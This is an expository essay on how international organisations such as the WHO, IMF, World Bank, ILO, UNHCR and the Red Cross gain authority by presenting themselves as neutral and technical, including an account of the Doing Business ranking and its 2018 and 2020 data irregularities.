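# How international bodies gain authority by presenting themselves as neutral and technical

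## Authority, neutrality and expertise in international organisations

An international organisation is a standing body that states set up, usually by treaty, with its own staff and rules. Examples include the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Member governments sit on the governing bodies and vote. A secretariat of permanent staff does the daily work of gathering figures, drafting texts and carrying out what the members have agreed. Most secretariats cannot use force and have little money beyond what governments give them.

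Governments often defer to international bodies. Ingo Venzke, in *International Bureaucracies from a Political Science Perspective* (2008), gives an example from trade law. When two governments in a WTO dispute cannot agree within 20 days on who should hear it, the head of the secretariat may choose the panel, and the states then argue their case before people they did not pick. One explanation is that secretariats present themselves as impartial servants of agreed rules and as technical experts, and enough people accept that description. This explanation matters for both old and new organisations, including the UN's scientific panel on artificial intelligence, which can advise governments but cannot instruct them.

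Ian Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) gives three reasons why anyone obeys a rule: fear of punishment, a calculation that obeying is in their interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. Rule by fear should be easy to see, because it takes a great deal of surveillance and enforcement, and compliance drops when the enforcer stops watching. International organisations can do little of either, so fear of the organisation itself cannot explain much, though fear of a powerful state behind it might. Self-interest and legitimacy remain, and they are hard to tell apart from outside. Hurd admits that researchers cannot observe a government's motives directly and have to infer them from its behaviour.

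### Terms that are easy to confuse

Power, the broadest of these terms, covers any means of getting others to do something, including threats and payment. Authority is the capacity to get others to defer to one's judgements or rules without force or payment. A finance ministry responds to power when it cuts its budget because the IMF will not otherwise lend, and defers to authority when it adopts a growth forecast because the IMF issued it. Authority also differs from persuasion. Ole Jacob Sending (2017), in *Recognition and liquid authority*, borrows the theorist Friedman's point that in a relation of authority, a statement carries weight because of who makes it. A ministry that recalculates the forecast and gets the same number is therefore not deferring to the IMF.

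Some scholars define authority more narrowly. Hooghe (2017), in *International Authority*, ties political authority to a recognised obligation to obey. This definition suits a court or the UN Security Council, but it excludes the many bodies that only publish findings and advice, even though governments treat their findings as settled. The wider definition is therefore more useful here.

Legitimacy is an audience's belief that an organisation's exercise of authority is appropriate. As Hurd stresses, an outsider cannot judge whether a rule is just from one government's belief that it is legitimate. An organisation can also have authority that its audience does not consider legitimate. Venzke describes the Security Council committee that listed terrorist suspects. A listing froze a person's assets, and when Venzke wrote there was usually no discussion in the committee and no judicial review.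 A government could routinely carry out such a freeze and still think the procedure indefensible.

Four further qualities tend to travel together in the way organisations describe themselves, and each is possible without the others.

- Neutrality means taking no side between parties, or on the political question that divides them. A relief agency that feeds people on both sides of a front line, and offers no view on who should win, is neutral.
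- Impartiality means applying the same rule to every party, even where the result favours one of them. A trade panel that reads the treaty the same way for the United States as for a small exporter is impartial, although its ruling will hand one of them a victory.
- Independence is freedom from instruction. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and asks governments not to try to influence them. Venzke observes that governments generally break their half of the bargain.
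- Technical competence is specialist knowledge and the skill to use it. An epidemiologist in a government laboratory may have plenty of competence and no independence at all.

### Barnett and Finnemore on bureaucratic power

The best-known account of how these qualities turn into influence comes from two American political scientists, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore. They set it out in a 1999 article, *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, and developed it in a 2004 book, *Rules for the World*. Scholars in their field who agreed on little else treated international organisations as tools that states had built and controlled. Barnett and Finnemore objected that they could not find one detailed field study in which an organisation behaved like that.

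Their alternative begins with Max Weber, the German sociologist who wrote about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. Weber wanted to know why people submit to rule. In some societies they had followed a gifted leader, and in others a master whom tradition had placed over them. In modern states they obey officials because of the office they hold. A tax inspector's demand is binding because a properly enacted general rule gives whoever holds the post the right to make it, not because of the inspector's charm or ancestry. This is rational-legal authority, which rests on impersonal rules and offices. "Rational" refers to the knowledge that goes into the rules, since officials use what their society recognises as relevant expertise to decide how to reach a goal. Barnett and Finnemore give the everyday example of an official who apologises and points to the rules, leaving the applicant with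 nobody to argue with.

Weber also described bureaucratic administration as, in Venzke's translation, "exercise of power by way of knowledge". Officials work on a subject for years and accumulate files, training and experience that their political masters lack. That makes them better servants, but it also lets them shape the policies they are only meant to carry out.

Barnett and Finnemore's central claim is that both features make officials powerful by making them look apolitical. Bureaucracies present themselves as "impersonal, technocratic, and neutral—as not exercising power but instead as serving others", and they gain authority from doing so only if others accept this claim. Weber doubted such claims and thought that cultural values usually stood behind a bureaucracy's stated function. Barnett and Finnemore agree, arguing that an organisation always serves some values, even if they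 are good ones.

The article names two sources of authority, rational-legal legitimacy and control over expertise and information. The later book lists four, as does the pair's chapter in Barnett and Duvall's collection *Power in Global Governance*. An organisation has rational-legal authority because it is a bureaucracy. Delegated authority is lent by states for a stated task and is formally limited to that task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* notes that the purposes and terms of the founding treaty limit what such a body may do. Moral authority depends on being seen to serve shared values rather than one side's interests, which is why UN peacekeepers take care not to look like the instrument of a great power. Expert authority rests on recognised specialist knowledge, and it helps explain why the World Bank has had more influence over development policy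 than its share of aid money would suggest.

States can in principle withdraw delegated authority, which seems to set it apart from the other forms. But someone has to interpret the mandate, usually the secretariat, which draws on its rules and specialists to do so.

According to Barnett and Finnemore, this kind of authority lets a secretariat do three things. First, it can classify people and situations in ways that have consequences, as when the UN's refugee agency decides who counts as a refugee. Second, it can fix the meanings of terms. "Security" had mostly meant the safety of states from invading armies, but after the Cold War, officials in several organisations argued that it should cover the safety of individuals, including their safety from poverty, environmental damage and their own governments. Accepting this wider meaning implies accepting that human rights abuses inside a country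 may be the UN's business. Third, it can spread norms, or standards of how a proper state behaves. Their example is police training in non-Western countries, which expands into remaking the legal system because a professional police force needs courts, the courts need trained lawyers, and the lawyers need a code of law.

Barnett and Finnemore do not assume that any of this turns out well. They use "pathology" for behaviour that defeats an organisation's own stated goals and that grows out of its bureaucratic culture, and they describe five ways in which it happens:

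- procedures become ends in themselves;
- universal rules flatten local differences;
- small exceptions to a safeguard harden into normal practice;
- staff who share one professional training stop taking in information from outside;
- departments with different cultures pull the organisation in contradictory directions.

Their example of the flattening is the IMF's conduct in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. IMF officials prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly what they had prescribed in Latin America, to governments that had not been overspending. The IMF later admitted that this made matters worse. The advice was wrong because the IMF treated every borrower alike, which is also much of what makes a lender look impartial.

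Barnett and Finnemore support their theory with illustrations, mostly from the UN system. They say they can show what bureaucracy makes possible or probable, but they offer no laws of the form "if X, then Y". Sending is more critical, arguing that their list of sources of authority, though "a highly potent classification", cannot explain why one body gains authority and another does not. The UN's peacekeeping department came to manage peace operations around the world, while its Department for Economic and Social Affairs hardly figures in the governance of the world economy. Yet both belong to the same organisation, and both can point to rules, specialists and shared goals. In Sending's view, scholars have treated authority as something an organisation has, when it is a relation that depends on what other actors recognise as a mark of authority in that field at that time.

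This objection is fair, but it applies to only half of the theory. Barnett and Finnemore had already written that the claim to neutrality needs acceptance. However, they focused mostly on the claim and said much less about who accepts it and why.

### The older hope that experts could replace politics

Barnett and Finnemore treat the unpolitical appearance of international organisations as a source of power. For most of these organisations' history, their supporters saw being unpolitical as the reason for having them. In *International Organization as Technocratic Utopia* (2021), Jens Steffek traces the idea that scientists, lawyers and officials should manage international relations in place of politicians and diplomats. He divides its history into four phases: a pioneering phase between the Congress of Vienna and the First World War, a utopian phase between the wars, a phase from the 1940s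 to the 1960s when the idea dominated the building of institutions, and a slow decline that began in the 1970s and is still incomplete.

Jan Eijking (2023), in *The Technocratic Legacies of International Organisations*, identifies some of the people behind this technical style. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) imagined a world council of scientists and technicians, and some of his followers were involved in the first international unions, for the telegraph in 1865 and the post in 1874. Those unions introduced formal membership, voting procedures and a permanent secretariat, a design that later founders copied. They also admitted many small states, which gained a say over technical terms well before they had much say in other matters. By 1919 the technical style was deliberate. Raymond Fosdick, an American lawyer who became a senior official of the new League of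 Nations, predicted that its duties would "inevitably be more non-political than political".

The fullest theory of this kind is David Mitrany's functionalism, set out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). Mitrany thought that governments would keep quarrelling over territory and prestige, but that they shared many practical needs that nobody seriously disputed. He proposed that states hand each need to a separate agency, whose shape and powers would depend on the technical nature of its task. He expected that as the agencies multiplied, the area left for politics would shrink and habits of joint work would produce a world community. The theory depends on a distinction between practical and political matters. Venzke thinks this distinction holds in particular cases at best, and gives the example of ICANN, the body that administers internet domain names. Its apparently technical work has included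 deciding whether to allow addresses in non-Latin scripts and whether pornography should have its own domain.

In a separate paper, *Legitimating Global Governance*, Steffek finds that advocates of such bodies relied on three themes throughout the twentieth century: technical competence, efficient problem-solving, and the impartial defence of the public interest against those who would use politics for private gain. Secretariats make similar claims about themselves today. Steffek interprets recent popular resistance to international organisations, especially in the European Union, as partly a reaction to technocrats' broken promises.

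Eijking notes that in the nineteenth century the language of impartial science also served to justify empire, and that the League's mandates system helped colonial rule to continue under an international label. This does not prove that technical language is always a cover, but it does mean that sincerity is a poor test of whether it is, since many of the people involved believed what they were saying.

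### States as the makers of neutral agents

A rival school explains deference more simply, arguing that states build neutral bodies because such bodies are useful to them. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, identify centralisation and independence as the two properties that make an organisation worth having. Centralisation gives states a single standing place for joint work, and independence gives the organisation some freedom to act without asking its members each time. On this view, governments deliberately make organisations neutral, knowing that they give up some control by doing so.

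Principal-agent theory, which political scientists took from economics, treats member states as principals and the organisation as their agent. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), define delegation as a conditional grant of authority from principal to agent. The simplest motive for it is specialisation, since frequent, repetitive and expert work is more efficient to delegate. Other motives depend on the agent's independence. States in an arms treaty want to know whether the others are cheating, and they cannot trust a report from an inspector whom the suspect controls. An outside enforcer makes a state's promises more credible. States that expect to disagree over the meaning of a text want an arbitrator whom neither side controls.

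Abbott and Snidal add a less flattering motive, which they call laundering. States can use an organisation to do things that would look illegitimate if one state did them alone. If a former colonial power demanded domestic reforms from a former colony in return for a loan, it would provoke outrage, but an international lender can make the same demand with less objection. The two schools come closest here, because laundering works only if an audience believes that the organisation is more than its most powerful members. This is the belief that Barnett and Finnemore describe, and states use it to get what they want.

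Agents do not always do what their principals want, a problem known in the theory as agency slack. Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, explain its two forms: shirking, in which the agent does not make the effort, and slippage, in which it moves policy away from what the principals want and towards its own preferences. States have four main defences: writing a tight contract, screening appointees, demanding monitoring and reports, and setting up other bodies as a check.

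Barnett and Finnemore object that principal-agent theory has to assume what the agent wants before it can predict anything. This is harder to do for an international organisation, which begins with a mission statement written by its principals, than for a lawyer, who had a practice and a livelihood before taking on the client. Theorists usually assume that officials want bigger budgets and wider remits, but many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations. Cortell and Peterson object in turn that scholars in Barnett and Finnemore's tradition can explain where staff preferences come from (mostly professional training) but have said little about when staff get their way.

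The two schools also explain failure differently. Barnett and Finnemore look for causes in an organisation's own culture, while Hawkins and colleagues attribute the peacekeeping failures in Bosnia and Rwanda to states' decisions to withhold authority and capacity from the peacekeepers.

### When an organisation displeases a powerful member

The accounts differ most usefully when a secretariat does something that a powerful government dislikes. Under principal-agent theory, the government will try to use its controls over the staff, and the outcome depends on how hard these are to use and on what the other members think. If the members agree, the staff will give way or will have anticipated the objection and avoided the conflict. If the members are divided, the staff can exploit the division. Voting rules matter a good deal because, where members need unanimity to overrule the staff, a single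 government that is content with a decision can protect it. *IGOs as participants in an Authority Relationship* (2021) points out that a like-minded group of powerful governments may be the effective principal even in an organisation with worldwide membership, in which case other members' objections count for little.

By the same reasoning, the powerful government may instead complain but accept a loss in one case to keep the organisation useful for later ones. An organisation that never ruled against it would be no use for laundering or for making promises credible.

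On Barnett and Finnemore's account, governments still have these controls, but using them has a different drawback. Other governments, officials and publics believe that the organisation is applying the rules, so an open attack on it looks like an attack on the rules. A displeased government would probably try to weaken that belief first, by calling the staff biased or incompetent or by producing its own experts, and the staff would probably respond by pointing to their mandate and methods. Hurd noted this kind of contest in 1999, observing that some institutions try to appear more legitimate to increase compliance, while their opponents try to delegitimise them to reduce their power. Barnett and Finnemore would also expect an organisation to persist at times in a policy that no powerful member wants, because the policy follows from its routines. They concede that strong states sometimes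 drive what organisations do, and leave the question of when to case studies.

The schools disagree about whether a secretariat is protected by votes and contracts or by an audience. Both can explain the most common observation, that a secretariat and a powerful member get along without visible conflict, because the staff may be obeying or the government may be deferring. Bauer (2024), in *Means of bureaucratic influence*, lists several studies that find secretariats influential across a range of policy fields, and treats the degree and precise conditions of that influence as the questions that still need work.

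Cases of open change are more informative, and Cortell and Peterson examine two. Before the SARS epidemic, the WHO did not issue travel warnings and had no authority to enter a country to check whether its government was following agreed practice on communicable disease. The medical professionals on its staff initiated the change. At the WTO, judges hearing a case against the United States gave non-state actors new standing in disputes. In both cases, the staff's professional outlook explains what they wanted, as Barnett and Finnemore would expect, and the staff shifted policy away from what the member states preferred. But each group needed the open or tacit support of at least some member governments.

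## How political choices are turned into technical ones

Officials who want governments to accept something new argue that the matter is technical and that they have the knowledge to deal with it. They rarely argue that their political view is better. Political scientists use the term depoliticisation for presenting a choice between competing interests or values as a technical matter. Barnett and Finnemore made it central to their theory of bureaucratic power but wrote little about how officials do it day to day.

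### Practices at the labour and environment agencies

Marieke Louis and Lucile Maertens, two political scientists who worked inside UN organisations, have filled much of that gap. Their 2021 book *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* draws on about ten years of interviews and observation. Maertens spent three months in 2011 as a research assistant at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in Geneva. She later volunteered in the UN's peacekeeping department in New York and observed UNEP's office in Haiti. Louis held a similar post in 2010 at the International Labour Organization (ILO), where governments, trade unions and employers negotiate labour standards. She sat in on its conferences and board meetings until 2013.

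Louis and Maertens both kept hearing the same sentence, "We don't do politics!" A Canadian government delegate to the ILO insisted to Louis that his post was not political, and a Nigerian delegate told her that the ILO dealt with "technical, labor-related issues". Interviews and observation are a good way to learn how people make an issue look technical, but they cannot show how often people do it or how many listeners believe them. Louis and Maertens also acknowledge that their cases come from separate projects and do not allow a strict comparison.

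They sort the practices they saw into three groups, one of which relies on expertise. Staff claim specialist knowledge and then describe the problem in terms their specialism can handle. UNEP, a small body with a modest mandate, got into post-war work this way. In 1999 its staff persuaded the Russian and American ambassadors to let it assess environmental damage in the Balkans, largely because of its scientific competence. It cited that mission as experience when it proposed to do the same in Afghanistan. A UNEP coordinator described these assessments to Maertens as "neutral and science-based", but they usually end with advice to governments. The 2007 assessment of Sudan recommended new legislation, along with investment in environmental management to support peace in Darfur.

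Numbers help turn political choices into technical ones. UNEP's first report on natural resources and peacebuilding gives preliminary findings from sixty years of civil wars, which suggest that conflicts associated with natural resources were twice as likely to restart within five years. Louis and Maertens do not dispute the figure, but they object that it isolates one factor from many interrelated causes, and that UNEP is the UN's expert on that factor.

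Secretariats also make political choices look technical through the format of their advice. They produce guides, maps, checklists, training courses and collections of "best practices", which present advice as if it were information. Maertens gives an example in Rinaldi's *Why International Organisations Hate Politics* (2022), a podcast transcript from the UN library in Geneva. Governments disagreed about what UN peacekeepers should do for the environment, including what equipment they should bring. UNEP and the UN's training institute produced an online course on the subject, and responsibility for acting on it passed to the peacekeepers who took the course.

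The remaining group concerns time. Delegates postpone a decision, attach further issues to it and call it urgent for so many years that the word loses its force. Eventually few people remember the original dispute. Louis and Maertens trace this in disputes over seats on the UN Security Council and the ILO's governing body, and over the distribution of votes at the IMF. These cases fit the definition of depoliticisation less well than the others, because prolonged talks about the Security Council veto do not make anyone think it is a technical matter.

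Member governments use the same methods as staff, and they do not always succeed. In 2006 the workers' representatives at the ILO, most governments and the secretariat supported a resolution calling for an end to all future use of asbestos. The employers' group, backed by Canada, Switzerland and China, replied that a ban raised specialised medical, economic and legal questions requiring expert opinion that the ILO could not supply. The resolution passed despite these objections.

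Louis and Maertens doubt that much of this is planned. They find three "logics" behind it, which cover both motives and unintended effects. One is practical, since staff need governments' permission to work and get it more readily for a technical job. Another is the wish to gain or keep a field of activity. In the 1990s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began to issue standards on subjects that the ILO regarded as its own, such as safety at work. According to Louis and Maertens, the two organizations clearly disagreed about regulation, but each avoided the argument by stressing its technical mandate. They stopped collaborating in 2017 because ISO would not accept that the ILO's standards ranked above its own.

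The third motive is to avoid blame. An organisation that has only given technical help can hold governments responsible for the results. Louis argues in Rinaldi's transcript that when peacekeepers commit sexual abuse, the UN concentrates on the individuals and says less about the structures and culture that made the abuse possible.

### Who counts as a refugee

Classification is the most ordinary way of turning a political choice into office routine, and the work of the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, shows how much can depend on it. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Governments chose this definition and could have chosen a different one. It excludes people who flee persecution but stay within their own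 country, and fleeing hunger is not enough to qualify.

Governments with their own asylum systems usually apply the refugee definition to individual claims, and UNHCR staff often do so where a government cannot or does not. The official asks only whether a person's account fits the definition, so the fairness of the definition does not come up. People recognised as refugees gain protection against being sent back to danger, and often access to aid, while those classed as economic migrants can usually be deported.

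Barnett and Finnemore add that the category "refugee" affects how officials treat the people in it. Field staff came to see refugees as powerless by definition, so they saw no need to consult them about asylum or about when to send them home. Barnett and Finnemore report a similar pattern at the World Bank, which had criteria for telling a peasant from a farmer or a day labourer. These labels mattered because the Bank's staff treated only some of the groups as having knowledge relevant to development.

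The refugee case also shows that keeping discussions technical can protect the weaker party. Marion Fresia, whose work Louis and Maertens discuss, found that UNHCR's lawyers steered meetings towards fine points of international law to stop governments reopening contested standards. This closed off a political debate about what refugees are owed, but refugees may well have been better off without it, since many governments would have liked to reduce their obligations.

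### The World Bank's charter and the poor of Lesotho

The World Bank's charter gives its staff a legal reason to describe their work as technical. The Articles of Agreement of 1944 forbid the Bank and its officers to interfere in any member's political affairs or to let a member's political character influence their decisions, which must rest only on economic considerations. The rule reassures borrowers of every ideology, but it also gives staff an incentive to describe whatever they want to do as economics. For decades they treated corruption as a political subject they could not raise. In 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, began to speak of it openly as an obstacle to development, which brought it within the Bank's business without changing the charter.

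*The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), by the anthropologist James Ferguson, is the best-known study of the effects this way of thinking can have in practice. It examines development agencies in Lesotho, a small, poor country surrounded by South Africa. Most rural households there depended on wages that men sent home from South African mines, but World Bank planners described a traditional farming economy that lacked roads, credit, markets and modern methods. Much of the households' poverty came from the loss of farmland to white settlers in the nineteenth century and from the terms on which apartheid South Africa employed the men. A development agency could do nothing about either cause. It could supply roads and advice on cattle, so planners attributed the country's poverty to a lack of such things.

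The project Ferguson studied in the mountain district of Thaba-Tseka largely failed to change how people farmed. But it left a road and a new administrative centre, which gave the government more control over a district where it had been weak. Ferguson did not think anyone had planned this. In a passage that Louis and Maertens quote, he wrote that development agencies depoliticise poverty "by promising technical solutions to the sufferings of powerless and oppressed people".

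Other anthropologists have objected that Ferguson makes the outcome look too automatic. David Mosse, who also studied aid projects, argued that this kind of account overlooks the variety of interests behind any policy and the officials, villagers and contractors who adapt a project to their own purposes. The objection weakens Ferguson's general theory more than his reading of Lesotho, where the diagnosis badly misdescribed the country's economy.

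### How Doing Business turned regulations into scores

Numbers can simplify on a much larger scale than a project document. When the UN Development Programme was designing its Human Development Index around 1990, the economist Amartya Sen objected that one figure for health, education and income was too crude. Its main architect, Mahbub ul Haq, wanted a number simple enough to compete with national income for attention, and replied that he needed "a measure of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" (quoted in Louis and Maertens).

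The World Bank's Doing Business reports applied the same idea to regulation. According to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, the series grew from five indicators covering 133 countries in the 2004 edition to twelve covering 190 in the 2020 edition, and ten of those twelve counted toward an overall ranking. The first full ranking appeared in 2006.

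The Bank's staff began by collecting figures from local experts, mostly lawyers and accountants, about a standard imaginary firm. For starting a business they counted the number of official procedures, the days these took, the cost as a share of average income, and the minimum capital that the founder had to deposit. These quantities are in different units, so the staff converted each to a common scale. In later editions this was the "distance to frontier", which the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's Doing Business Report* (2017), from a group critical of the Bank, describes as the absolute distance from best practice. The formula for each item was

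score = 100 × (worst − actual) ÷ (worst − best)

If the best performance is one day and the worst is 101 days, a country where registration takes 21 days scores 100 × (101 − 21) ÷ (101 − 1), or 80. The staff then averaged the scores within each topic, averaged the topic scores, and ranked the countries by the result.

The World Bank calculated its Ease of Doing Business index with simple arithmetic, after making political choices about what to measure. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons 2019) describes the index as a measure of what regulation costs a private firm, leaving out what anyone else gains from it. With few exceptions, a government raised its score by cutting the time or cost of doing business, so a safety inspection or an environmental review counted as a delay. Trade unions and the ILO objected that the index ignored what deregulation did to workers, and the Bank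 eventually removed the labour components. After that, the index rewarded neither weaker nor stronger labour protection. The Bank also had to choose whether to count legal restrictions on women in business. When it included its data on them, Saudi Arabia and similar countries fell sharply in the ranking.

A plainer technical problem was also that the index measured rules on paper. Two economists compared it with the Bank's own surveys of firms and found large differences. In some countries ranked poorly for construction permits, some firms got their permits faster than firms in better-ranked countries.

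The Bank's staff explained in a 2005 paper that politicians and journalists could easily understand a single rank, and that this created pressure for reform: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

### How governments reacted

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the ranking worked, using several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others. They first gathered 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries mentioned the ranking. In half of those countries, officials had publicly committed to a target. Russia's target was to rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018.

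By 2015 more than 50 governments had reform committees that used the Doing Business data. Between 2007 and 2014 these governments carried out an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and they rose 11 places in the ranking while the others fell 13. These figures alone prove little, because governments that set up such a committee presumably cared more about reform to begin with. Stronger evidence is that each reform moved a country with a committee up by about 1.03 places, compared with about 0.55 for a country without one. This suggests that the committees were choosing reforms for their effect on the ranking.

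The researchers also asked whether reform sped up when the full ranking began in 2006. They tracked four measures of how hard it is to start a business in 134 countries, controlling for income, growth, type of government and World Bank loans. All four improved faster after 2006. But regulation was already getting lighter in most places, and once the researchers accounted for a steady trend, only two measures still showed a clear break. The cost of starting a business was about 5 per cent below the trend, and the number of procedures about 2 per cent below. Both results are statistically weak. The researchers call the effects modest and note that the Bank had already been publishing partial data for several years, which makes any break in 2006 harder to detect.

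Their strongest evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which 150 American investment professionals rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same four facts about growth, inflation, unemployment and income, which came from India. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. Investors who saw the rank of 30 scored the country 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. Those who saw no rank scored it almost a full point higher than those who saw 130, although this gap shrank to 0.6 after the researchers adjusted for the investors' backgrounds. A rank of 30 did not reliably raise scores compared with no rank. The experiment shows that a rank can affect a professional's judgement, but not how much it affects actual investment, because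 real investors have far more information.

In India, the World Bank's Doing Business ranking influenced both election campaigns and government policy. Narendra Modi campaigned for prime minister partly on the country's poor ranking, and after he took office in 2014 he set a target of 50th place and later of 30th. His government drew up reforms that closely followed the Bank's categories, including one to cut the time for registering a business from 27 days to one. Officials also lobbied the Bank for a better score. With the Bank's help, the government then ranked India's own states. Before a 2015 election in Bihar, the state's chief minister issued a challenge to debate development. India's finance minister dismissed it, saying that "the economy speaks through statistics and not through debate" and that Bihar ranked 21st while Gujarat, which Modi used to run, ranked first.

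A measure that the Bank had presented as objective data was now being used against opponents in an election, and the minister cited its technical character as a reason not to discuss policy. Modi's opponents did not accept this. When India rose 30 places to reach 100th, opposition leader Rahul Gandhi told voters that the government was listening to outsiders and should ask Indians whether business had become easier.

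### How China kept its place

By 2017 governments valued a good rank enough to press for one, and the Bank needed things from those governments. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what followed. The Bank had hired Machen, Jones and their colleagues, lawyers at the firm WilmerHale, to investigate. They reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

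China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that this did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was in delicate negotiations to raise more capital from its members, including China. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. China had improved in absolute terms, but countries ranked near it had improved more.

The day after a manager cleared the report for printing, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team to discuss how to raise China's position. The aides asked for a calculation that included Hong Kong, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team considered using only the better of the two cities in China's data, Beijing and Shanghai, but the same change would have raised some of China's competitors too.

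A small group then looked for individual entries that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting other countries' scores. They found three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. In one, the team had given a Chinese law on secured loans only partial credit. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the team could defend giving it more credit, and because only China had such a law, no other country's score changed. The three changes raised China's score by almost one point and returned it to 78th place. According to the investigators, Georgieva thanked a senior official for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

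The investigators found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse the Chinese officials of misconduct. Georgieva was running the IMF by the time the findings came out. In a statement quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the account of her role. The IMF's board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in her post.

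In the 2020 edition, the team changed Saudi Arabia's data to move it past Jordan to the top of the list of most improved countries, and withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which dropped off the list. Machen and colleagues traced both decisions to Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, who told them that suspicion of the Azerbaijani government justified withholding the credit. Saudi Arabia was then paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects that Doing Business measured. Most of the employees the investigators interviewed raised this conflict of interest.

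Several of these changes would have been hard to fault individually. The investigators called some of the 2020 decisions plausibly justifiable, because the rules they broke were unwritten. Any index of this kind depends on hundreds of small judgements, such as how much credit a law deserves. Staff normally make them in good faith, and outsiders cannot see them. In 2017 managers could therefore settle a diplomatic problem by changing some of these judgements.

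The Bank ended the series in September 2021. In a statement that appears in The Anchor's *World Bank discontinues ease of doing business reports after ethics review*, it called trust in its research "vital". The replacement, Business Ready, first came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank no longer calculates an overall ranking, so a prime minister has no single number to adopt as a target. Instead, it gives separate scores for the quality of regulations, for the public services that help firms comply with them, and for how things work in practice, and it surveys firms as well as experts. It covers labour again, and gives credit for some rules because they benefit workers or the wider public. People at the Bank still decide what deserves credit, but more of those decisions are now visible.

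### Whether the technical form earns its keep

Critics such as Ferguson hold that technical language hides who gains and who loses. The usual reply is that hostile governments would not cooperate at all without it. Maertens accepts much of this reply. In Rinaldi's transcript, she says that playing "the apolitical card" is often the only way for organisations to do the work that governments set them up to do. Her example is an environmental programme in Central Asia after the Cold War, where relations were so tense that the organisations had to be seen as completely impartial. They gained access by concentrating on cleaning up and protecting the environment.

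The Balkan mission of 1999 is better evidence, because the Russian and American ambassadors both agreed to let UNEP's scientists in even though their countries were bitterly divided over the war in Kosovo. But the account of why they agreed comes from a member of UNEP's team, and we can't know whether they would have refused an openly political proposal.

An organisation that gains access to a country by presenting its work as technical cannot easily challenge whoever holds power there. The ILO's programme for China for 2016 to 2020 is an example. Freedom of association is one of the ILO's founding principles, but China does not allow trade unions independent of the state. Louis and Maertens found that the ILO's documents carefully avoided the subject and referred instead to building "harmonious labour relations". The programme did cover minimum wages, collective negotiation and the settling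 of disputes. Chinese workers may have gained something that a more outspoken ILO could not have delivered, but the programme left out the issue that mattered most to the ILO's founders.

Foreign donors treated Burundi's recovery from civil war as a series of technical tasks, including elections. In 2010 international bodies "technically validated" a vote that opposition parties had boycotted. Five years later the president sought a third term, and violence returned. The researcher Sidney Leclercq argues that the donors' focus on procedure gave the country's rulers room to become more authoritarian. The rulers might have done so anyway, but the donors had given up their means of objecting.

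Presenting an issue as technical helps opponents cooperate in fewer cases than defenders of the practice suggest. It works best when both sides want a fact that neither would accept from the other, such as how badly a river is polluted. The World Bank's Doing Business rankings were a different case, because governments were competing for places and each had a reason to lobby. The technical form did little to bring opponents together and mainly made the Bank's preference for light regulation harder to argue with.

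Cooperation does not seem to require that the choices stay hidden, either. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank put its methods in writing, bring in outside auditors and consider giving researchers the underlying data. These steps would have left the ranking just as technical, but made it much harder to change three entries for China in the last days before publication without anyone outside the Bank noticing.

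## How refusing to take sides earns moral authority

Some organisations claim no special knowledge but still get into places that are closed to outsiders. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners of war, traces missing people and brings relief to both sides of a conflict. It is a private Swiss association founded in 1863, not an international organisation in the strict sense. But the states that joined the Geneva Conventions have given it a mandate, and most governments treat it as if they had set it up themselves. Its authority is moral because it depends on people believing that its delegates serve the victims of a war rather than either army.

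### What the Red Cross trades for access

To visit prisons, the ICRC first promises not to take sides. An ICRC memorandum extends this promise to anything people might see as taking sides, which rules out most public comment on a war. In exchange, the authorities let delegates in on conditions the ICRC sets in advance. Delegates must be able to see every detainee, enter all the premises detainees use, and talk in private with anyone they choose for as long as they need.

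Prisoners decide whether to tell the visiting ICRC delegates anything. A prisoner who complains about a beating will still be under the guards' control when the delegates leave, and the ICRC recognises that detainees will speak openly only if they trust its delegates with the information. The delegates privately report what they learn to the prison commander or the responsible ministry and press for changes.

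The authorities holding prisoners have their own reasons to allow visits by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC criticizes them in private, and in a war between states they usually want the same visits for their own captured soldiers. They also need to believe that the delegates will stay silent later, so the ICRC asks courts not to call its staff as witnesses. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this argument and refused to let prosecutors question a former ICRC interpreter.

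In its *Frequently asked questions*, the ICRC warns that if it made every discussion public, warring parties might stop talking to it and detainees could be left without any oversight. This is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because the results of the private talks are usually confidential.

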